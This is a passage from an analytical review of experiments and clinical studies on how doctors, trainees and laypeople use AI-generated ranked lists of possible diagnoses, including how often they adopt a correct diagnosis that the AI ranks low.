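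## What happens to a correct diagnosis that the AI ranks low

In the earlier formula, a list's advantage over a single suggestion depends on a_r, the chance that the clinician adopts a correct diagnosis from rank r. Most experiments report only the clinicians' overall accuracy, which isn't enough to calculate a_r. A few also report what participants did with individual entries. These data suggest that a correct diagnosis low on the list mostly helps clinicians who had already thought of it, at least when they can give only one answer.

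### Which entries the skin cancer raters moved to

Tschandl and colleagues checked how their classifier had ranked each rater's final diagnosis. When raters changed their diagnosis after seeing the classifier's seven probabilities, they almost always switched to the one it ranked first. When they kept a diagnosis that the classifier had not ranked first, it had usually ranked that diagnosis second or third.

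In 1,313 cases, the rater's initial diagnosis differed from the first entry on the classifier's list. Raters switched to the first entry in 685 of these cases (52%), and they switched more often when the classifier gave that entry a much higher probability than the rater's own diagnosis.

Choosing the first entry is usually sensible for someone who can give only one answer. Consider a hypothetical classifier that gives a mole 60%, a benign keratosis 25% and a melanoma 10%. A rater who accepts these figures should answer "melanoma" only if she notices a feature that the classifier missed and that is more than six times as likely in a melanoma as in a mole. She might want a biopsy anyway, but the raters had to name a disease. A rater who first answered melanoma may have noticed such a feature, which gives her some reason to keep her diagnosis, but a rater who first answered dermatofibroma has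 no reason to choose the third entry over the first two.

A correct diagnosis at rank 3 that the rater had not thought of is therefore very likely to go unused. If clinicians never adopt a low-ranked diagnosis that is new to them, a_r cannot be higher than the share of these patients whom they would have diagnosed correctly before seeing the list. In the worked example, the list needed an adoption rate of 65% to match the single suggestion. Clinicians would have to name the right disease unaided, and keep that answer after seeing the list, for at least 65% of the patients whose correct diagnosis was at ranks 2 to 5. The skin cancer raters were right unaided on 63.6% of all images, and probably on a smaller share of the images that the classifier got wrong.

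The test with deliberately altered probabilities supports the same conclusion. Raters who started with a wrong answer could have found the right one below first place, but accuracy fell, so more raters gave up a correct answer than switched to one.

It is less clear whether seeing a correct diagnosis in second or third place made raters more willing to keep it, because no group saw only the first entry. The rater and the classifier looked at the same image, so a rater who disagreed with the first entry would often have picked the second or third even without seeing them listed.

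The lower entries also had little chance to help in this task. All the raters knew the seven possible diseases in advance, so the display could not remind them of one they had forgotten. A doctor in general medicine has hundreds of diseases to remember, and an entry at rank 7 may be one she had not considered.

### Where list diagnoses end up in a doctor's answer

In the second analysis by Harada and colleagues, the AI listed ten diagnoses and doctors could give up to three. Among doctors who saw the list, 70.2% of diagnoses (344 of 490) appeared somewhere on it, compared with 55.1% (267 of 485) among doctors who did not see it. The difference of about 15 percentage points (8.9 to 21.4) is a better measure of the list's influence than the 70.2% alone.

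The influence was smallest on the doctor's first answer:

| Place in the doctor's answer | On the AI's list, doctors with the list | On the AI's list, doctors without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 141 of 176 (80.1%) | 123 of 176 (69.9%) | 10.2 points |
| Second | 116 of 173 (67.1%) | 85 of 172 (49.4%) | 17.6 points |
| Third | 87 of 141 (61.7%) | 59 of 137 (43.1%) | 18.6 points |

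Doctors with the list wrote 77 more diagnoses that were on it, and only 18 of these were first answers. The table gives each diagnosis's rank in the doctor's answer, not on the AI's list, so it does not show whether doctors took these diagnoses from the top or the bottom of the list.

The extra diagnoses from the list seem to have replaced the doctors' own ideas almost one for one. The two groups wrote nearly the same number of diagnoses, 490 and 485, but doctors without the list wrote 218 that were not on it, compared with 146 for doctors who had the list.

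Doctors who replace their own diagnoses with ones from the AI's list can become less accurate when the list is wrong. In the eight vignettes whose lists lacked the correct diagnosis, 56.1% of the diagnoses from doctors with the list were on it, compared with 39.9% for doctors without it. Doctors with the list gave 107 diagnoses that were not on it, and so could be correct, compared with 149 from doctors without it. Doctors with the list also gave fewer correct answers, perhaps because its wrong entries replaced some right ones, though the difference could be chance.

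In the study by Harada and colleagues, there is no sign that doctors trusted the AI's list less when it was wrong. Seeing the list raised the share of doctors' diagnoses that matched it by 16 points when it was wrong (from 39.9% to 56.1%) and by 13 points when it was right (from 70.9% to 84.1%). The researchers think that doctors could tell good lists from bad ones to some degree, because doctors with a list matched it less often when it was wrong. But doctors who never saw a list also matched it less often on those vignettes, and they can't have been judging its quality.

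Most interns said they looked at the AI's list soon after reading the vignette, before forming their own, while most residents and attending physicians said they wrote down their own diagnoses first. Seeing the AI's list increased its overlap with the interns' lists by 27 points, with the residents' by 15 and with the attending physicians' by 7. The increase for attending physicians was small enough to be due to chance.

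Reading the list early may therefore make it more influential, which would help or harm depending on the list's quality. But interns also know less medicine, and only three of them had the list. It seems to have given them something to write when they were short of ideas, because they filled 94% of their answer lines, compared with 83% for the two interns without it.

### When the right diagnosis is on the list but rarely first

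*Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system*, a trial with 102 medical students, happened to include a case whose correct diagnosis the AI ranked low. Students wrote an ordered list of diagnoses for each of three written cases of rheumatic disease (disorders that mostly affect the joints). Some worked alone and others used Ada, an app that asks about symptoms and suggests possible causes. Ada's lists differed from student to student, presumably because students gave it different information. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis came first and, in brackets, how often it was on the list at all.

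| Case | Ada's own list | Students without Ada | Students with Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% (43%) | 37% (40%) | 47% (55%) |
| 2 | 51% (98%) | 87% (94%) | 84% (100%) |
| 3 | 4% (51%) | 35% (59%) | 20% (51%) |

In the third case, Ada listed the right diagnosis about half of the time but almost never put it first. Students who used Ada put it first less often than students who worked alone. The 15-point gap could be chance if each group had about 50 students, but there is no sign that Ada helped by listing the correct diagnosis in a low position. Students with Ada were also no more likely to include the diagnosis anywhere on their lists, so the problem was not just the order.

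Ada's probabilities may have made matters worse. In many situations, the app gave wrong diagnoses a higher average probability than correct ones, so a student who believed those numbers had a reason to move the correct diagnosis down.

*Clinician Performance and Prominence of Diagnoses Displayed*, a 2003 study by Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, looked directly at the position of the correct diagnosis in the list. In the study, 70 internal medicine residents each worked on four difficult cases. They wrote their diagnoses, consulted QMR, the list program from the 1980s, and revised their answers. They also saved the last QMR screen they had looked at, so the researchers knew what was on it. When QMR was used as well as possible, the right diagnosis was among its first 20 suggestions for every case.

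Residents' answers changed depending on whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the screen. A gap in the resident's knowledge could cause both the low rank and the failure to adopt the diagnosis. In the same study, residents who were already considering the correct diagnosis were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently, probably because they entered the findings that pointed to it. Those who got it at a low rank, or not at all, were often the ones who had not thought of it. The result therefore may not mean that doctors ignore entries after the tenth.

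The same difficulty affects any program that works from the doctor's own description, including the language models that suggested diagnoses from radiologists' descriptions of scans. To measure the effect of rank itself, researchers would have to randomly vary the position of the same correct diagnosis in the list.

### People without medical training

A large experiment published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026 found that many laypeople ignored the AI's list of possible diagnoses, although they might be expected to use a list more freely because they have few diagnoses of their own to defend. The participants were 2,345 US adults who had looked for information about a skin problem in the past year, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026).

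The Google researchers Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe the design. Each participant saw photographs and a medical history from a real patient and imagined that the case was their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three sources of help:

- The first group used the tools they already knew, such as web search.
- The second group saw three to seven conditions suggested by an AI, on cards that they could scroll through and open for textbook pictures and details.
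- The third group saw the same kind of cards, but the conditions came from a panel of dermatologists, to imitate an AI that is always right.

In Lutton (2026), 7.9% of participants named the condition correctly with web search, 22.8% with the AI's suggestions and 36.2% with the dermatologists'.

The last figure is surprising. Sayres and Liu write that an answer was correct if it matched the dermatologists' list of possible diagnoses. The third group's cards were that list, so participants could apparently have scored by typing the name on any card. Nearly two-thirds did not do this, unless the scoring was stricter than the description implies.

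The AI made people more willing to name a condition (just over 62% did, compared with 41% of the web-search group) and more accurate when they named one (about 37% were right, compared with 19%). If the third group was as willing to answer as the AI group, 38 of every 100 people in it named nothing, 36 named a condition from the dermatologists' list and 26 named something else.

A smaller 2025 study, which Sayres and Liu also describe, gives a likely reason why people pass over a correct card. In the study, 110 people used an app on their own skin problems just before they spoke to a clinician. The clinicians judged the app's predictions consistent with their own assessments 86% of the time. The app raised people's ability to name their condition by 260%, but the share who got it right was still low.

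Participants relied heavily on comparing the textbook pictures with their own skin. Someone whose eczema is milder than the pictured case, or is on another part of the body or on darker skin, could see the right card and reject it, whereas a dermatologist knows how much one disease can vary. Sayres and Liu recommend showing pictures with a range of skin tones, body parts and severities.

Choosing the right card also had little effect on what people planned to do next. In the large experiment, 60% of the web-search group and 63.5% of the group with dermatologists' cards chose an appropriate next step. The AI's cards made no significant difference, and 30% of the people who had them chose a step less urgent than a dermatologist would advise, slightly more than the 27% with web search.

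A chatbot may never show the user the right condition. In a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, gave medical scenarios to members of the public. Given the scenarios directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same scenarios with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

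Ignored correct answers explain only part of that 60-point gap. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. The models also sometimes gave misleading or wrong answers. If a user with meningitis doesn't mention a stiff neck, the model may never suggest meningitis, so the user has no correct diagnosis to accept. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World* reports that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how badly real users would do. The trial used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts.

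### Not seen, not believed or no room

Someone using an AI's list may leave the correct diagnosis out of her answer for three reasons. She may never look at that entry, she may look at it and think it wrong, or she may think it possible but have to leave it out because her answer has room for only one diagnosis, or three. A shorter list would help if people don't read to the end, better evidence would help if they don't believe an entry, and allowing more diagnoses in the answer would help if they run out of room.

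To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know what the person looked at and how many answers she could give.

| Experiment | Answers allowed | Record of attention | What the data can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | 1 | Clicks on similar images, but none on the probabilities | None of the three |
| Harada and colleagues | 3 | What doctors said about when they read the list | Lack of room, if a line was blank |
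| Kostopoulou and colleagues | 1 | The list stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds | An entry that was never on display |
| Berner and colleagues | 20 | The last screen the resident saved | Lack of room, and an entry that was never on display |

Lack of room is the easiest cause to test. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, doctors with the list left the third line blank in 35 of 176 answers, so they could have added another diagnosis without removing one. Across the eight vignettes with good lists, they left 18 lines blank, so at least 70 of their 88 answers were full. They missed the right diagnosis 14 times in these vignettes. The article does not report how many of those 14 answers had a blank line, but someone could count them from the data, which the researchers offer on request.

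Residents in Berner and colleagues' study could write 20 diagnoses and still stuck closely to their first ideas, so a limit on answers can't explain this. Such a limit could explain much of the skin cancer result, where raters could give only one answer and almost never switched to a diagnosis lower on the AI's list. By contrast, internists who could list ten diagnoses probably adopted most of the correct ones that they had missed and AMIE had listed. The cases and the AI were also very different, so the limit on answers is only one possible reason for the contrast.

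It is harder to establish whether people saw an entry. Tschandl and colleagues counted enlarged images, but raters could see the thumbnails without clicking, so the counts don't show which entries they saw. Readers had to scroll to see all the skin-condition cards, so a scrolling log would show which cards never appeared on the screen. For a list that fits on one screen, researchers would need an eye tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking.

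Doctors may pay very little attention to a diagnosis even when it is on the list. In the British trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, GPs were guaranteed 20 seconds with the early list of about 17 diagnoses, little more than a second for each. Some GPs who missed a listed diagnosis may have skimmed past it, while others may have read it, asked a question or two and ruled it out.

There is better evidence that trust in the AI affects how much people take from its list. In the experiment by Harada and colleagues, 78.0% of the diagnoses made by doctors who trusted the AI and saw its list were on that list, compared with 55.0% for trusting doctors who did not see it. For doctors who did not trust the AI, the figures were 60.8% and 55.2%. Trusting and distrusting doctors were given the same ten entries and the same three lines to fill, so the difference probably comes from how they judged the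 entries. However, some distrusting doctors might not have read the list, and their answers would not reveal this.

Researchers could separate disbelief from inattention by asking the clinician to mark every entry as plausible or implausible before she writes her answer. If she marks the correct diagnosis as implausible, she saw it and did not believe it. If she marks it as plausible but leaves it out of her answer, she either ran out of room or preferred another diagnosis. Marking every entry forces her to read the whole list, though, so she may adopt more of the lower entries than she would in a clinic.

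## Evidence from clinics and from what clinicians say they want

Most of the doctors in the experiments on photographs and written cases could not feel the skin, ask another question or order a test, as a doctor in a clinic can. Some patients in a clinic also have diseases that the AI's developers never trained it to recognise.

Five studies published between 2022 and 2026 tested AI lists with real patients. Three compared doctors who had a list with doctors who had none. None of the five included a group that saw only one AI diagnosis, so they can't show which form works better in a clinic.

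### Trainees with skin patients in Korea

Kim, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, studied 285 cases of skin growths that a patient or doctor suspected of being cancer. At two Korean hospitals, 11 dermatology trainees and 7 interns took each patient's history, examined and photographed the growth, and wrote up to three diagnoses. What happened next depended on whether the patient's ID number was odd or even:

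- In the AI group, the trainee uploaded one photograph to a classifier that covers 178 skin diseases. It returned three diagnoses and a malignancy score from 0 to 100, and the trainee could then revise her answer.
- In the control group, the trainee looked at the photographs again and could also revise her answer.

The reference diagnosis came from a biopsy in 270 cases, and only an exact match counted as correct. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

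| Where the correct diagnosis was | AI group, before | AI group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67 of 144 (46.5%) | 84 (58.3%) | 65 of 141 (46.1%) | 73 (51.8%) |
| Anywhere in the trainee's answer | 79 (54.9%) | 103 (71.5%) | 94 (66.7%) | 96 (68.1%) |

In the AI group, trainees' first diagnoses were right 11.8 percentage points more often after they saw the list (P = 0.008). Control trainees gained 5.7 points after a second look without it. The control group's gain could be due to chance, but it was about half the size of the AI group's, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.27). Some of the AI group's gain may therefore have come from the second look rather than the list.

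The second look and the AI's list seem to have helped in different ways. Control trainees, who took a second look without the AI, got eight more first diagnoses right but added the right diagnosis to only two more answers, so they were mostly moving up diagnoses they had already written. With the AI, 24 more answers contained the right diagnosis. After subtracting the control group's gains, the AI's benefit was about 15 points for including the right diagnosis anywhere in the answer and 6 for putting it first. Well under half of the improvement therefore carried over to the first diagnosis, much as it did for the dermatologists whom Groh and colleagues gave one suggestion. The subtraction is rough because interns saw more of the patients in the AI group, and because that group began 12 points behind on including the right diagnosis and so had more room to improve.

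Trainees in the AI group changed 41 of their 144 first diagnoses, 29 to the right answer and 12 to a wrong one. Their correct diagnoses rose by 17, from 67 to 84, which equals 29 minus 12, so all 12 wrong changes must have replaced a correct diagnosis. The article may have left out swaps of one wrong diagnosis for another. The trainees lost 12 of their 67 correct first diagnoses (18%), about one for every two or three they gained.

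The trainees still did better than the classifier, whose first entry was right 53.5% of the time, probably because they had examined the patient and it had one photograph. The correct diagnosis was second or third on the classifier's list in 25 cases and missing from the list in 42. Kim and colleagues do not report in how many of those 25 cases the trainees adopted the correct diagnosis.

The list was weakest on cancer. The classifier ranked a malignant disease first for only 12 of the 23 cancers and included one among its three entries for 18. The malignancy score was "medium" or "high" for 22 of the 23, but also for about 40% of the benign growths. Trainees saw the list and the score together, so the study doesn't show what either did alone. With both, the trainees mistook 7 benign growths for cancer, down from 14, and their first-choice diagnoses caught 17 of the 23 cancers, down from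 18.

Han and colleagues then tested AI help in a randomized trial at one Korean hospital (*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*, 2022). According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, nonexpert doctors were right 53.9% of the time with the AI and 43.8% without it (P = 0.019). This is better evidence than the earlier study because the AI was assigned at random, although the doctors knew which group they were in.

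The trainees' top-1 accuracy fell by 12.2% in cases where all three of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Such cases may be common, since the list in the earlier Korean study missed the right diagnosis 29% of the time. The fall is consistent with the small losses that Harada and colleagues saw with bad lists.

### General practitioners in Catalonia

Escalé-Besa, Yélamos and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis*, tested an AI called Autoderm on 100 consecutive patients of 11 GPs. For each patient, the GP wrote down up to three diagnoses and then uploaded a photograph. Autoderm returned five diagnoses, ranked by probability, from the 44 it covers. A dermatologist also diagnosed the patient remotely from the photograph.

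For most patients, the reference diagnosis was the one this dermatologist and a second dermatologist agreed on. They disagreed in 37 cases, and a third dermatologist then sided with one of them. This dermatologist was therefore almost certain to be counted as right in the other 63 cases, which makes the last row of the table look better than it should.

| | First diagnosis right | Right among first three | Right among first five |
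|---|---|---|---|
| GPs | 64% | 76% | |
| Autoderm, all 100 patients | 39% | 61% | 72% |
| Autoderm, the 82 patients whose disease it knows | 48% | 75% | 89% |
| Dermatologist, remotely | 72% | 90% | |

The article's abstract calls Autoderm's 89% comparable to the dermatologist's 90%. But Autoderm had five answers instead of three, and the 89% excludes the 18 patients whose disease it could not name. A GP can't know in advance whether Autoderm can name her patient's disease, so the 72% is more relevant to her. Strict scoring lowered Autoderm's results slightly, because it lost credit for answering "nevus" (a mole) when the reference diagnosis was a subtype of mole, a distinction that doesn't affect the patient's care.

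It is unclear whether Autoderm did worse in the clinic than in the laboratory, because two papers on the same study report different laboratory accuracy. The 2023 article gives top-1 and top-5 accuracy as 49.3% and 81.7%. The study's protocol, *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Diagnostic Decision Support Tool in Skin Disease* (Escalé-Besa, Fuster-Casanovas and colleagues, 2022), gives 31.7% and 68.1%.

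Autoderm's first entry was right for 39% of patients, compared with 64% for the GPs, so copying a single suggestion from it would have made them less accurate. The right diagnosis was at ranks 2 to 5 of its list for another 33 patients. With the worked example's invented figures for clinicians' behaviour, the list would match the single suggestion if GPs adopted about 54% of those diagnoses, compared with about 76% for the Korean classifier's list of three. The true figure is probably higher than 54%, because GPs this accurate would often reach the right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion.

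The researchers asked the GPs three yes-or-no questions about each patient, but did not score the diagnoses the GPs made after seeing the list. GPs said the AI helped them think of other possible diagnoses for 92 patients and helped with the diagnosis itself for 60. For 34, they thought it would have made the dermatologist's opinion unnecessary.

The list lacked the right diagnosis for 28 patients, so at least 20 of the 92 favourable answers were about such lists. These lists can still be useful if they remind the GP of something she should rule out. But a GP's feeling that the list broadened her thinking is weak evidence that it led her towards the right diagnosis.

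### Emergency departments and urgent care

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (2025) reports a large trial with patients of Isabel, the list program that Sibbald and colleagues tested on written cases. Four Swiss emergency departments each used Isabel during some periods and not during others. The registry entry, Veeva's *Digitalized differential diagnosis broadening in emergency rooms*, lists 1,218 participants.

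The patients had non-specific complaints, for which a longer list might be expected to help most. Swissinfo reports that 18% of patients in each group had problems with the quality of their diagnosis over the following two weeks. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error is at least four percentage points either way, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

This outcome matters more to patients than top-k accuracy, but it can't explain the failure. Isabel may have left out the right diagnosis, doctors may have ignored it, or they may have been about to order the right tests anyway.

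A trial comparing a list with a single suggestion would probably need to be even larger, because both groups would have AI help and the difference between them would be small. If doctors were right about 55% of the time, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take roughly 1,550 patients in each group.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 adults had a text chat with AMIE, a language model, up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a US academic medical centre. AMIE asked about their symptoms and presented possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the clinician.

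The researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, and it was among the first three in 75%. An earlier version of AMIE did much worse on the journal puzzles that McDuff and colleagues used, but those cases were much harder than the usual urgent care visit.

About one in six of the correct diagnoses on AMIE's lists ranked below third, so lists of three would have left them out. The 90% may be somewhat too high, because patients could take AMIE's ideas to the appointment, and a clinician who heard them may have been more likely to record one of them as the diagnosis. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the list made anyone's diagnosis more accurate.

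### When clinicians consult the AI

Clinicians' accounts of how they use AI suggest that the best format for its output may depend on when they look at it. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma. Seven were melanographers, technicians who photograph skin and pick out suspicious lesions. Twenty-five of the 30 had used imaging systems with AI tools.

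Many experienced clinicians said they decided first and then opened the AI for reassurance. Some consulted it as a second opinion only when they were still unsure. Experienced melanographers noticed newer colleagues using it as a guide from the start, and one less experienced melanographer admitted to relying on it.

The clinicians seemed more comfortable overruling the AI when they used it as a checker or second opinion than when they treated it as an expert. One dermatologist would cut out a worrying lesion even if the AI called it benign. Another had expected AI to help beginners most but now thought the opposite, because a user needs experience to know when to ignore it.

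Partridge and colleagues did not ask whether clinicians preferred a list or a single answer. A long list seems a poor way to check a decision, though, because a doctor's own diagnosis, even a wrong one, is more likely to appear among ten entries than to match a single one. When the list omits the correct diagnosis, as half of the lists in Harada and colleagues' experiment did, any match with the doctor's diagnosis will seem to confirm a mistake. A long list is more useful to a doctor who has no firm diagnosis in mind yet.

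Clinicians may also behave differently from how they describe themselves. Several experts told the interviewers that AI rarely added to their judgement, yet the altered probabilities in the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues misled experts as well as beginners. The interviewers recruited through their professional contacts, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, where clinicians see a lot of skin cancer and may feel less need for help.

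### Accuracy and coverage in physicians' rankings

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what physicians value in a case analysis. For each of nine cases, they collected six analyses from language models and three from physicians. Each analysis contained an interview with a simulated patient, a main diagnosis with any secondary diagnoses and complications, and a treatment plan. A separate group of 37 physicians scored analyses from 1 to 5 on seven qualities and ranked the nine analyses of each case from best to worst.

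The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts an analysis's rank from its scores. Rank 1 is best, so a negative coefficient means a higher score goes with a better rank.

| Quality | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | −0.58 |
| Logic of the questions asked | −0.44 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | −0.36 |
| Soundness of reasoning | −0.33 |
| Treatment coverage | −0.26 |
| Diagnostic coverage | −0.23 |
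| Appropriateness of treatment | −0.18 |

If the model has the usual logistic form, one more point for accuracy multiplies the odds of a worse rank by e^(−0.36), or about 0.70, and one more point for coverage multiplies them by about 0.79. Accuracy seems to count for more, but the coefficients differ by only 0.13 and have standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, so the difference could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues did not test this difference.

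Even if the gap were real, the result would be weak evidence about lists. Xu and colleagues define diagnostic coverage as whether the diagnosis includes all major conditions, relevant complications and necessary differential diagnoses. An analysis could therefore score well if it mentioned the patient's second disease but offered no alternative to the first. The physicians also had the reference answers on screen while they scored. Someone who already knows what is wrong with the patient has little use for other possibilities, so this probably made coverage look less valuable than it would be in a clinic.

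The physicians judged finished analyses without using them to make diagnoses, so the rankings show which analyses they liked but don't measure which would make them more accurate. Preference and benefit can differ, as when the radiologists rated all three of GPT-4's formats as similarly helpful although only the chain-of-thought explanations clearly improved their diagnoses.
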